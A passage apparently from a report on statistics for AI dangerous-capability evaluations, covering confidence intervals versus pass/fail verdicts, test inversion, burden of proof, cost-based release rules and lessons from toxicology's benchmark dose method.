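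Feldman and Cousins (1998) explain the construction with a graph in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*. Possible results are on the horizontal axis and possible true values are on the vertical axis, so the acceptance region for each true value is a horizontal line segment. After the experiment, one draws a vertical line at the observed result. The confidence set is all the true values whose segments the line crosses.

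### The correspondence theorem

Write $C(x)$ for the confidence set after $x$ successes and $P_p$ for probabilities when the true rate is $p$. Step 4 defines the set in terms of the regions, and the definition also works in reverse:

$$C(x)=\{p_0 : x\in A(p_0)\},\qquad A(p_0)=\{x : p_0\in C(x)\}.$$

Both formulas express the same fact: $p_0$ is in $C(x)$ exactly when $x$ is in $A(p_0)$. The test-interval correspondence is the theorem that, for any tolerated error $\alpha$,

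$$P_p\big(X\in A(p)\big)\ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P_p\big(p\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } p.$$

To prove that valid tests give a valid confidence set, suppose the true rate is $p$. The set $C(X)$ contains $p$ exactly when the result $X$ falls in $A(p)$. Because the test of $p$ is valid, this happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Conversely, suppose that $C$ has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, and let the evaluator reject a rate $p_0$ whenever $C(X)$ excludes it. If $p_0$ is the true rate, the probability of rejecting it is $P_{p_0}(p_0\notin C(X))$, which is at most $\alpha$, so the test is valid. Shaw (2019), in the University of Bath lecture notes *Statistical Inference*, calls this relationship a duality and describes it as a general property of tests and confidence sets.

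The proof uses only the test of the true rate, so an invalid test of some other rate would not reduce coverage. But because the true rate is unknown, the evaluator needs a valid test for every rate, not only for the score threshold.

A margin that is wide enough at one threshold can be too narrow at another. At a threshold of 10 percent, the clearing test passes a model with 4 or fewer successes. An evaluator might therefore reject any rate at least 5.5 points above the observed share, and report the observed share plus 5.5 points as an upper bound. At 10 percent, this is exactly the clearing test, with its 2.4 percent chance of a false clearance. But a model with a true rate of 30 percent scores 24 or fewer about 11 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50 percent scores 44 or fewer about 14 percent of the time. In both cases, the reported bound is below the true rate. The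 bound is sound for a reader who compares it only with 10 percent, but a reader who compares it with 50 percent is relying on a test with almost three times the usual tolerated error.

An evaluator who has only a valid test of the threshold can still report a crude confidence set. If the model passes, the set is every rate below 10 percent. If it doesn't pass, the set is every rate from 0 to 100 percent. Any finer bound requires tests of other rates.

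The theorem also requires knowing how the probability of each count depends on the success rate. Neyman recommended his method to a statistician who "is certain" of the form of that relationship, but an evaluator can seldom be certain that attempts are independent.

### The upper bound for 100 attempts

Inverting the clearing test for every rate gives the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934. For $x$ successes, the bound $U$ is the rate at which a count of $x$ or fewer has a probability of exactly 5 percent:

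$$P(X\le x \mid U)=\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{100}{k}U^{k}(1-U)^{100-k}=0.05 .$$

With no successes, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes $(1-U)^{100}=0.05$, so $U=1-0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3.0 percent. For other counts, $U$ is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $100-x$, which software can compute. The bound is 8.9 percent after 4 successes and 10.2 percent after 5.

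The bound is below 10 percent exactly when the clearing test passes the model. The probability of scoring $x$ or fewer falls as the true rate rises, and the bound is the rate at which that probability is 5 percent. If the bound is below 10 percent, the probability at 10 percent is under 5 percent, so the test rejects and the model passes. If the bound is above 10 percent, the probability at 10 percent is still over 5 percent, and the test doesn't reject. A reader who sees a published bound of 8.9 percent can therefore tell whether the model passes at 10 percent or at any other threshold.

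The flagging test gives a lower bound in the same way. Together, the two bounds form a 90 percent interval, which runs from 3.3 to 12.7 percent after 7 successes.

Because counts are whole numbers, the error can't be exactly 5 percent at every rate. *Metaprop*, a paper on software for combining the results of several studies, explains that Clopper-Pearson intervals therefore have coverage of at least the stated level. Statisticians call such intervals conservative. Feldman and Cousins regard this as a drawback, because conservative intervals have less power to reject false values. They argue that someone who wants more than 90 percent coverage should choose a higher confidence level.

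A common remedy is the mid-p method, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* describes it as an approximate method that aims for average coverage close to the stated level. In the example with 100 attempts, it would change the verdict after 5 successes. At a true rate of 10 percent, a count below 5 has a probability of 2.4 percent and a count of exactly 5 has a probability of 3.4 percent. The mid-p value is

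$$0.024+\tfrac12(0.034)=0.041,$$

so the model passes. However, the real probability of a false clearance at 10 percent is now 5.8 percent. That is a small excess, and it might be acceptable, but the evaluator can no longer promise a limit of 5 percent.

### Different regions, different intervals

Neyman's second step requires a region with enough probability but doesn't specify which counts belong in it. The regions described so far leave out only low counts. An equal-tailed region leaves out both low and high counts, excluding at most 2.5 percent of the probability at each end.

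Feldman and Cousins proposed another way to choose. For each count, they compare its probability at the hypothesised rate with its probability at the rate that fits it best, which for $x$ successes in 100 attempts is $\hat p=x/100$:

$$R(x)=\frac{P(x\mid p_0)}{P(x\mid \hat p)} .$$

Counts enter the region in decreasing order of $R$ until their total probability reaches the required level. All three choices are valid, but they give different 95 percent confidence sets.

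| Way of choosing the region | Region for a rate of 10% | Set after 0 successes | Set after 4 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided (low counts left out) | 5–100 | 0–3.0% | 0–8.9% |
| Equal-tailed | 5–16 | 0–3.6% | 1.1–9.9% |
| Ordered by likelihood ratio | 5–16 | 0–3.0% | 1.4–9.4% |

The one-sided set has the lowest upper bound after 4 successes because the evaluator has allotted the whole tolerated error to that side, but as a result the set never excludes a low rate. Even after 60 successes, it would contain zero, although a single success proves that the rate isn't zero.

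The difference is greater in the problem Feldman and Cousins were working on. A physicist counts events from a possible new signal, but the detector also picks up an average of 3 background events. (Participants in a biology evaluation who would complete the procedure without a model are a similar background.) If the true signal averages 0.5 events, then at the 90 percent level the one-sided region contains every count from 1 upwards, the equal-tailed region contains 1 to 7, and the likelihood-ratio region contains 0 to 6.

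A physicist who observes no events would therefore reject a signal of 0.5 with either of the usual regions. Both regions also reject every other signal, including zero, so the confidence set is empty. The likelihood-ratio method avoids this by comparing how probable the observation is under different signals. The probability of observing no events is 3 percent if the signal is 0.5, but only 5 percent if there is no signal. Because the observation is unlikely whatever the signal, it is only weak evidence against a signal of 0.5.

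### Empty and misleadingly narrow sets

A careless choice of regions can produce an empty set, so Neyman required every possible result to belong to at least one region. He also ruled out gaps, so that the set would always be an interval. The correspondence theorem holds without either condition. Purdue University's *Interval Estimation* uses the word "set" because inverting a family of tests doesn't always give an interval.

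In *Why it doesn’t make sense in general to form confidence intervals* (2013), a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that an empty set is tolerable because it shows that the statistical model doesn't fit the data. He worries more about the case where the model barely fits, because the set is then very small and readers take a small set as a sign of precise knowledge.

A confidence set can look very precise only because the data nearly contradict the evaluator's assumptions. Suppose the 100 attempts in a capability evaluation are split evenly between two tasks, and the evaluator assumes that the success rate is the same on both. The evaluator rejects a rate if the count on either task is too low or too high for it. Each of these four checks has at most a 1.25 percent chance of rejecting the true rate, so the total chance is at most 5 percent. If the model succeeds 0 times on one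 task and 9 times on the other, the confidence set runs from 7.6 to 8.4 percent, entirely below the 10 percent threshold. The set is this narrow because almost no common rate is compatible with both counts. With 10 successes on the second task instead of 9, it would be empty.

A commenter called Larry replied to Gelman that every confidence interval corresponds to a test and every test to an interval, whatever method produced them. Gelman accepts this for intervals with guaranteed coverage, but he objects to treating test inversion as the general recipe for an interval, because a single test must then both check the model and estimate the rate. An evaluator can separate the two jobs by first testing whether the tasks have a common rate and reporting that result beside the interval. The Clopper-Pearson bound for a single total count is never empty, but it can't reveal the conflict between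 the tasks.

### Choosing the form of interval after seeing the result

Feldman and Cousins say that an experimenter may choose any kind of region as long as the data don't influence the choice. In their example, a physicist measures a small quantity with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The physicist reports a 90 percent upper limit if the result is below 3 and a two-sided 90 percent interval if it is above 3. They call this policy "flip-flopping", and it breaks the 90 percent coverage guarantee.

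Suppose the true value is 2. The upper limit is the result plus 1.28, so it falls below 2 whenever the result is below 0.72, which happens 10 percent of the time. The two-sided interval begins at the result minus 1.64, so it lies entirely above 2 whenever the result is above 3.64, which happens 5 percent of the time. The physicist's intervals therefore miss the true value in 15 percent of experiments, so their coverage is 85 percent instead of 90.

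An evaluator could make the same mistake with good intentions by publishing an upper bound when a model does badly, because the reader wants to know how capable it could be, and a full interval when it does well. Suppose the evaluator publishes a one-sided 95 percent upper bound after 10 or fewer successes in 100 and an equal-tailed 95 percent interval after 11 or more. If the true rate is 9 percent, the bound falls below it after 4 or fewer successes, which has a probability of 4.7 percent, and the interval lies entirely above it after 16 or more, which has a probability of 1.7 percent. The total probability of error is 6.4 percent. In terms of the theorem, the policy's acceptance region for a rate of 9 percent is 5 to 15 successes, which has a probability of only 93.6 percent.

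The likelihood-ratio method changes from an upper limit to a two-sided interval automatically as the signal gets stronger, so the physicist doesn't have to choose between them. The drawback is that the upper limit can be higher. For a measurement of exactly 0, the 90 percent limit rises from 1.28 to 1.64. *Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (2007) says the method eliminates the loss of coverage but proposes other solutions to flip-flopping. The simplest precaution for an evaluator is to write down the form of the interval before testing begins.

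### Power and the length of an interval

Two methods can have the same coverage and still differ greatly in how informative they are. Neyman illustrated this with two numbers drawn at random between zero and an unknown maximum. One method bases a 75 percent interval for the maximum on the sum of the two numbers, and another bases it on the larger number. If the numbers are 0.1 and 1.9, the first interval runs from 1.33 to 4 and the second from 1.9 to 3.8. The first includes values below 1.9, even though the maximum can't be less than 1.9. For any two numbers drawn this way, the second interval is less than three quarters as long as the first.

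The difference comes from the power of the underlying tests. A confidence set contains a false value whenever the test of that value fails to reject it, so more powerful tests exclude false values more often. The Ghosh-Pratt identity, which Jayanta Kumar Ghosh and John Pratt published independently in 1961, connects this to length:

$$E_p\big[\text{length of } C(X)\big]=\int_{p'\neq p}P_p\big(p'\in C(X)\big)\,dp' .$$

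The left side is the average length of the confidence set when the true rate is $p$. The right side adds up, over every false rate $p'$, the probability that the set contains it. UW-Madison's *Lecture 21* (2019) proves that the two sides are equal by writing the length of a set as the integral of a function that equals 1 inside the set and 0 outside it. Fubini's theorem lets us take the average over all possible results before the integral, and the average of this function at $p'$ is the probability that the set contains $p'$. Leaving the true rate out of the integral makes no difference because a single point has no length.

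If a model's true rate is 2 percent, the one-sided set from 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of containing the rate 3 percent, a 60 percent chance of containing 5 percent, and a 5 percent chance of containing 10 percent. The chance of containing 10 percent is also the chance that the model doesn't pass a clearing test with a threshold of 10 percent. Adding up these probabilities over all rates gives the set's average length, which is 6.1 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts, the tests have more power against every false rate above 2 percent, and the average length falls to about 2.9 points.

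Neyman called a system of intervals "shortest" if no other system with the same coverage covered any false value less often. He proved that such systems usually don't exist for two-sided intervals, because the test that is best at rejecting rates above the truth isn't the best at rejecting rates below it. They exist more often when only one limit matters, as for a consumer who wants to know the largest percentage of defective goods a batch might contain, which was one of his examples. An evaluator likewise wants to know the highest success rate a model might have. If attempts are independent, the clearing test has at least as much power at every rate below the threshold as any other test with the same chance of a false clearance at the threshold. Its upper bound therefore excludes rates above the true one as often as possible, apart from a small loss because counts are whole numbers.

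For two-sided intervals, statisticians usually settle for the best method in a restricted class. One such class is unbiased sets, which never contain a false value more often than the true one. O'Reilly's *Theory and Methods of Statistics* includes the theorem that the most powerful unbiased tests give the most accurate unbiased sets. Those sets also have the shortest average length in the class, by the Ghosh-Pratt identity.

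An evaluator who expects a particular result can also use this freedom to get a short interval if that expectation is right. Kabaila (2024) describes methods that do this while keeping the required coverage, though the intervals may be longer for other values of the unknown quantity. If the evaluator wrongly guesses that a model is nearly incapable, the interval will tend to be longer than necessary, but its coverage will still be valid.

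### Verdicts and intervals that disagree

The correspondence is guaranteed only between an interval and the tests used to build it. If an evaluator takes the verdict from one family of tests and the interval from another, the verdict and the interval can contradict each other.

The simplest mismatch is in the error rates. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* points out that a one-sided test with a 5 percent error rate matches a one-sided 95 percent interval or a two-sided 90 percent interval, but that researchers often report a two-sided 95 percent interval whatever the test's error rate. Suppose the score threshold is 9 percent and a model succeeds 4 times in 100. It passes the clearing test, because a model at the threshold would score that low only 4.7 percent of the time. But the equal-tailed 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 9.9 percent and includes the threshold, so a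 reader could easily think the evaluator had made an arithmetic error.

Widely used software contained another mismatch for years. In *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, Fay (2010) examined the standard functions of R, a programming language for statistics. One of his examples comes from a study of West Nile virus, in which 4 of 15 people with two copies of a gene variant had abdominal pain, compared with 50 of 619 others. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions in small samples, gave a p-value of 0.032. (A p-value is the smallest error rate at which the test would reject its presumption.) The test therefore rejected, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that the variant made no difference. But the 95 percent interval that R printed beside it, for the ratio of the odds of pain in the two groups, ran from 0.92 to 14.58,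 which includes 1, the value for no difference.

This is because a two-sided test for count data can be defined in several ways. R calculated the p-value by adding the probabilities of all results that were no more likely than the observed one. It calculated the interval by inverting a different test, which treats the two tails separately and allows half the error in each.

The same thing happens with a single success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 10 times in 100 and the threshold is 5 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, the probability of 10 or more successes would be 2.8 percent. The test also counts the 0.6 percent probability of 0 successes, because that result is less likely than 10 successes. The p-value is therefore 0.034, and the test rejects 5 percent. The equal-tailed test allows only 2.5 percent in each tail, so it does not reject 5 percent, and the Clopper-Pearson interval,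 from 4.9 to 17.6 percent, includes it. The evaluator can report that interval with its p-value of 0.056, or the p-value of 0.034 with its matching interval, which starts at about 5.3 percent. Either pair is consistent, but picking whichever looks better after the evaluation would be another form of flip-flopping.

Fay's R packages report each p-value with the confidence interval built from the same test, and for the equal-tailed method the two never disagree. Other methods give narrower intervals. *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a paper on software for ecologists, says that the interval Helge Blaker proposed in 2000 always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. But with Blaker's method or the one R uses for p-values, the rates that the test doesn't reject occasionally form two separate ranges. Software then reports a single interval that spans the gap and so includes a few rates that the test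 rejected. Fay considered these rare contradictions unavoidable. Klaschka later removed them for Blaker's method by slightly raising some of the p-values, so that the test no longer rejects any rate in the gap.

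## What does each form of verdict tell a decision-maker?

A verdict and an interval built from the same tests never contradict each other, but they give different amounts of information. The table compares them for the evaluation with 100 attempts and a score threshold of 10 percent, using intervals that allow a 5 percent error rate on each side.

| Successes | Clearing test | Flagging test | 90% interval |
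|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes | no flag | 0–3.0% |
| 4 | passes | no flag | 1.4–8.9% |
| 5 | does not pass | no flag | 2.0–10.2% |
| 15 | does not pass | no flag | 9.5–22.2% |
| 16 | does not pass | flags | 10.3–23.3% |

Someone who learns only that a model passed the clearing test can't tell whether it had 0 successes or 4. The intervals show the difference, because the upper end is 7 points below the threshold with 0 successes and about 1 point below it with 4.

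The difference is larger in the undecided band from 5 to 15 successes, where a "cannot rule out" finding belongs. After 5 successes, nearly all of the interval is below the threshold, and a developer might reasonably run more attempts before doing anything expensive. After 15, nearly all of it is above, and the developer would be wise to start preparing safeguards. A reader given both verdicts ("not cleared, not flagged") knows that the result is in the band, but not where. A reader told only "not flagged" can't tell whether it is in the band, because the phrase covers every count from 0 to 15.

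### Reading a result against a new threshold

Suppose a regulator later decides that the score threshold should have been 5 percent instead of 10. The regulator can work out the new verdicts from the intervals but not from the original verdicts. The interval after 0 successes still clears the model, but the interval after 4 doesn't, although both results passed at 10 percent. After 15 successes, the model is now flagged, because the lower end of its interval is 9.5 percent.

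The reader can even choose the new threshold after seeing the interval. To clear a model wrongly at a threshold $t$, the upper bound $U$ must be below $t$ while the true rate $p$ is at or above it:

$$U<t\le p .$$

A false clearance requires the upper bound $U$ to fall below the true value $p$, which happens in at most 5 percent of evaluations, however the reader picked the threshold $t$. The reader can therefore compare one valid bound with any number of thresholds without raising the overall chance of a false clearance above 5 percent. This holds even if the reader changes the threshold after seeing the result, though changing the form of the interval at that point breaks the coverage guarantee.

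A published count lets outsiders do the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The 95 percent interval is 0.33 to 3.09 percent, which is entirely below a 5 percent threshold but leaves open whether the rate is below 2 percent. This interval is for the rate per prompt, though, and Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. Nobody outside the company can work out the rate per response, which matters more to someone using the model.

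In a preliminary review of nine public documents on advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and denominator. Without those two numbers, an outsider can't check a verdict or compute an interval.

### The case for pass/fail

People who favour pass/fail verdicts worry mostly about what happens after the results arrive. The company that runs the evaluation usually wants to release the model, so a disappointing result gives it a reason to look for faults in the test. It may argue that the tasks were too easy, or that a real attacker would face obstacles the test left out. Some of these complaints will be correct, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell them from excuses. A cut-off announced before the evaluation settles how the company will respond to the result.

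Kaur wants evaluators to register their plans in advance, including the sampling strategy and decision criteria, to prevent developers from reframing the results later. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also recommends advance registration. It proposes that government AI institutes run a secure registry, with independent reviewers who examine the method before anyone collects data.

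A fixed cut-off also makes it clear when to act. If five successes mean that monitoring has to be switched on, engineers can build the monitoring while the tests are still running, and nobody has to debate the response once the results are in. An auditor can count the successes in the logs and compare them with the cut-off, and a second auditor should get the same answer. Auditors can't check a decision this way if they have only an interval, such as 2.0 to 10.2 percent, and no rule for acting on it. Executives could cite the same interval to justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

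The change in xAI's framework, which outsiders could notice because the draft thresholds were precise, supports this argument.

### The case for intervals

Critics usually object that a cut-off turns a small difference in results into a large difference in verdicts. The confidence intervals after 4 and 5 successes are almost the same, but a model with 4 passes and a model with 5 fails. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent passes the clearing test 44 percent of the time, so two tests of it would give different verdicts about half the time. The 10 percent score threshold is itself an estimate of where the danger begins, and the real risk doesn't change abruptly there.

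When a developer can only release a model or withhold it, supporters of pass/fail can reasonably argue that somebody has to choose the point at which the decision changes, and that an interval only hides that choice. But a developer often has more than two options. It might release a model freely if the upper end of the interval is below 5 percent, release it with monitoring if the upper end is between 5 and 10 percent, and otherwise restrict it to vetted users. A single interval is enough to choose among all three. An evaluator could support the same choice with several pass/fail tests at different thresholds, but would then have reported most of the information in the interval.

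An interval with a rule fixed in advance is also a commitment, so the argument from commitment is weaker than it looks. A developer could promise to add safeguards unless the upper end of the interval is below 10 percent. For every possible count, that promise requires the same action as the clearing test, and an auditor can check it just as easily. Reporting the interval as well doesn't loosen the commitment, because the developer is still bound by the rule.

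A remaining worry is that an interval makes it easier to argue that 10.2 percent is practically 10 percent, or to switch to a different threshold. After 7 successes the upper end is 12.7 percent, so a developer could announce that the rate is below 15 percent. This would be statistically sound, but the developer would have abandoned the threshold it promised to use. A report that gives the registered verdict first and then the interval ("not cleared at 10 percent; 3.3 to 12.7 percent") makes the substitution easy to spot. Reporting only the verdict would prevent the substitution, but readers would not learn how far the result was from the threshold, and a developer determined to reinterpret the result could still attack the test.

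### Who has to prove what?

A pass/fail verdict also depends on who carries the burden of proof, and this choice matters most when few tests are run. The next table uses a threshold of 10 percent and a significance level of 5 percent. The last column gives the rates that a "not flagged" result rules out, calculated from the highest count that the test does not flag.

| Attempts | Model at 2% passes the clearing test | Model at 20% avoids a flag | "Not flagged" excludes rates above |
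|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 88% | 60.7% |
| 30 | 55% | 61% | 35.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 13% | 22.2% |

With ten attempts, a model can't pass the clearing test even if it fails every attempt, because a model at the threshold would fail all ten 35 percent of the time. A developer that wants to release the model therefore has to run more attempts. Under a flagging test with the same ten attempts, a model that succeeds twice as often as the threshold allows avoids a flag 88 percent of the time. Further testing would mostly increase its chance of being flagged, so a company that suspects its model is dangerous has an incentive to test it as little as the rules permit.

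An interval makes this problem visible. Zero successes in ten attempts gives an interval for the success rate from 0 to 25.9 percent, so a careful reader would not conclude from it that the model is safe.

The last column also shows how to repair a flagging test. With 100 attempts, the test has a 95 percent chance of flagging a model whose true rate is 22.2 percent, so "not flagged at 10 percent" means the same as "cleared at 22.2 percent", with the usual 5 percent error. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar standard for studies of how much a model helps people do harm. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and ask researchers to choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruit enough participants to detect it with 95 percent power. If a study meets this standard and finds no effect, that result is arguably evidence of safety.

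They also recommend leniency in correcting for multiple tests, because a strict correction can hide real risks. This advice holds for flagging tests. The common Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error by the number of tests, so an evaluator who tests ten capabilities would use 0.5 percent for each. With 100 attempts, this raises the flagging cut-off from 16 successes to 19, which makes dangerous models harder to flag. For a clearing test, the same correction lowers the cut-off from 4 to 2, which makes a false clearance less likely. A reader who sees "corrected for multiple comparisons" needs to know whether the test was for flagging or clearing to judge whether the correction was cautious.

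There is still a reasonable case for flagging tests. Presuming that every model is dangerous in every imaginable way would delay useful products over risks that nobody seriously expects, and no developer has the budget to clear a model of them all. When a danger is unlikely and safeguards are expensive, it may be sensible to wait for evidence of danger. The argument depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and both can go into a formula.

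### A rule based on costs

Let $C_{\text{clear}}$ be the cost of a false clearance and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of a false alarm. After $x$ successes, releasing the model has the lower expected cost, or at least no higher a cost, if

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid x)\,C_{\text{clear}}\le P(\text{safe}\mid x)\,C_{\text{alarm}} .$$

Dividing both sides by $P(\text{safe}\mid x)\,C_{\text{clear}}$ leaves the odds of danger on the left and the inverse of the cost ratio $L=C_{\text{clear}}/C_{\text{alarm}}$ on the right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evaluation are the prior odds $O_0$ multiplied by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda(x)$, which is the probability of the result for a dangerous model divided by its probability for a safe one. The developer should therefore release the model only if

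$$\Lambda(x)\le\frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

Kaur derives this rule and applies it to a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The likelihood ratio then has to be 0.01 or less.

In the evaluation with 100 attempts, suppose that a dangerous model would succeed 10 percent of the time and a safe one 2 percent of the time. Then

$$\Lambda(x)=\left(\frac{0.10}{0.02}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^{100-x}.$$

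The ratio is 0.006 after 2 successes, 0.03 after 3 and 0.18 after 4, so the regulator should release the model only after 2 successes or fewer. The ordinary clearing test would also pass the model after 3 or 4. After 4 successes, the model still has a 15 percent probability of being dangerous, and the expected loss from releasing it is almost 18 times that from holding it back.

A cut-off of 4 would be right for someone with a cost ratio of 5 and even prior odds of danger, or a cost ratio of 100 and prior odds of 1 to 20. The customary 5 percent significance level also corresponds to some combination of cost ratio and prior odds, but an evaluator who adopts it by habit never has to defend those values. The rule makes them explicit but no easier to agree on. Outsiders suffer much of the harm from a false clearance, while the developer bears most of the cost of a delay, so a developer using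 its own costs would probably choose a lower ratio than the public would.

The rule also depends on the success rate assumed for a safe model. If that rate is 5 percent instead of 2 percent, the two kinds of model are harder to tell apart and the regulator's cut-off falls to 1.

These disagreements are a reason to publish the count or the interval, so that readers with different costs and prior odds can reach their own decisions. The disagreements also give a developer more numbers to adjust after an unwelcome result. Kaur's reporting template addresses this by requiring evaluators to state the cost ratio and prior odds behind their threshold.

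### Showing that a difference is small

Studies that compare people with and without a model often find "no significant difference", which means the same as "not flagged" in a flagging test. Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend equivalence testing, in which the researcher has to show that the difference is too small to matter.

The standard method for showing equivalence uses two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The two null hypotheses are that the model raises the success rate by at least $\delta$ and that it lowers the rate by at least $\delta$. The researcher declares the groups equivalent only if they can reject both hypotheses at the 5 percent level.

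The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5 percent. The two tests' 5 percent chances of error don't add up to 10 percent, because the true difference can't be both above $\delta$ and below $-\delta$. If the model raises the success rate by $\delta$ or more, we can wrongly declare equivalence only if the first test wrongly rejects, which has a probability of at most 5 percent. Requiring the second test to reject as well can't make the mistake more likely. The same reasoning applies to the second test if the model lowers the success rate by $\delta$ or more.

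Each test corresponds to a one-sided 95 percent bound, so the two tests together correspond to a 90 percent interval rather than the usual 95 percent one. The groups count as equivalent exactly when the 90 percent interval lies within the margins.

In an invented study, 24 of 200 people with a model complete a procedure, compared with 20 of 200 people who have only the internet. The study finds "no significant difference". The difference is 2 percentage points, and its 90 percent interval, by the usual normal approximation, runs from −3.1 to 7.1 points, so the groups are equivalent with a margin of 10 points. A study with the same success rates but 50 people in each group would also find "no significant difference", but its interval would run from −8.3 to 12.3 points, and the researcher could not claim equivalence.

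Only one of the two tests usually matters for a safety decision. A decrease in people's ability to build weapons is not a safety concern, so it is enough to run a clearing test, which checks for evidence that the increase is smaller than $\delta$.

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of test. Vaccaro and colleagues measure a model's effect as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of a safety concern. In the smaller invented study, the 90 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 3.1, so the study rules out a fivefold increase even though it can't rule out a rise of 10 percentage points. If 10 percent of people succeed without help, a fivefold increase means that half succeed with it, and it would be odd to worry only about increases that large. But if one person in a thousand succeeds without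 help, a fivefold increase adds only 0.4 percentage points.

### How toxicologists changed their method

Toxicologists have spent four decades arguing about a similar change. They use animal experiments to work out what dose of a chemical is safe for people. Researchers typically give several groups of animals different doses and leave a control group untreated. The traditional starting point for a safety limit is the highest tested dose at which they find no statistically significant harm, known as the no-observed-adverse-effect level or NOAEL. Regulators then divide it by uncertainty factors to allow for differences between animals and people, and among people.

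This amounts to a flagging test at each dose, and it favors small studies in the same way. Suppose a dose harms 20 percent of animals and the harm never occurs without the chemical. With 10 animals per group, a typical result is 2 harmed animals against 0 in the control group. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.24, so the dose can become the NOAEL. With 50 animals per group, the typical result is 10 against 0. The p-value falls to 0.0006, and the researchers have to look for a lower dose.

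Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, complained that smaller experiments tended to give larger values and that no general rules existed for finding a no-effect level. He proposed the benchmark dose as an alternative. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small effect in advance, called the benchmark response. A common choice is harm to 10 percent of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy.
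2. Fit a curve to the results from all the doses.
3. Find the dose at which the curve reaches the benchmark response. This is the benchmark dose.
4. Calculate a lower 95 percent confidence bound for that dose, and use the bound as the starting point for the safety limit.

If the curve has the right shape, the bound is the highest dose that would pass a clearing test whose threshold is the benchmark response. A small study gives a wide interval and a low bound, and therefore a stricter limit. A manufacturer that wants a higher limit now has a reason to pay for a better experiment.

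The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) recommends the benchmark dose over the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The NOAEL has to be one of the doses tested, and it does not reflect how steeply harm rises between them. Many readers also mistook it for a dose with no effect, but in simulations and reanalyses of earlier studies, doses that qualified as NOAELs caused harm in about 5 to 20 percent of cases beyond the control rate, on average. Even when no animal in a group of 10 shows harm, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate extends to 31 percent, and with 50 animals it extends to 7 percent.

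Replacing the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) with a benchmark bound can make a limit stricter or looser, depending on the data. EPA describes a large comparison of studies on harm to developing fetuses, with about 20 litters per group. When researchers measured the share of affected fetuses in each litter, the NOAEL was on average 0.7 times the benchmark bound for a 10 percent response. When they counted only whether a litter was affected, which discards information, the NOAEL was two to three times the bound, so the old method was more lenient when the data were less informative.

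The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adopted the benchmark dose in 2005 for substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, and extended it to other chemicals in 2009. In its latest guidance, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), EFSA again calls the method scientifically more advanced and recommends replacing confidence intervals with Bayesian ones, which attach probabilities to the unknown values themselves.

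Practice has changed more slowly than the guidance. For *Time to get off the fence*, Van Dam, Harford and Warne searched 30 years of literature in ecotoxicology, which studies harm to wildlife. They found 22 articles that criticised no-effect concentrations and one that defended them, yet researchers were still commonly publishing no-effect concentrations.

The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) recommends the benchmark dose as a complement to the older method, the NOAEL, and not as a replacement. One reason is that the benchmark dose doesn't suit some experiments, such as those in which harm appears only at the highest dose. EPA also accepts that the NOAEL is sometimes needed. Members of the committee added that risk assessors have long known the NOAEL's limitations and have built their procedures around them.

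The committee's other objections concern the freedom that the new method gives analysts, who have to choose a curve, often without knowing the biology that would justify one. EPA prefers to select a single well-fitting curve, while EFSA averages over several. The agencies also define the benchmark response differently for continuous measurements such as body weight. Different software can produce different bounds from the same data, and members of the Committee on Toxicity warned of "black box" tools whose users don't understand the results. Wignall, Shapiro and colleagues (2014), in *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments*, had already found a lack of consistency and transparency, so they put 880 data sets on 352 chemicals through one standardised procedure.

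An AI evaluator who estimates a single success rate from repeated attempts doesn't need a curve, so much of this disagreement doesn't apply. The choice of benchmark response is still relevant because it is in effect a score threshold, and EPA leaves it to be justified case by case. The Committee on Toxicity's concern that analysts may choose data sets that are easy to model over messier, more informative ones also applies. Confidence intervals are easy to calculate for automated tests with hundreds of scored attempts, but the most telling evidence about Astra was a handful of attacks elicited with experts' help, which were reported without an interval.

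## When can a test show that a capability is absent?

A few successful attacks were enough to show that Astra could break into well-protected software. But a model's success rate may be slightly above zero no matter how many times it has failed, so testing can't show that an ability is entirely absent. It can only support the claim that the success rate is below a stated level, with a stated risk of error.

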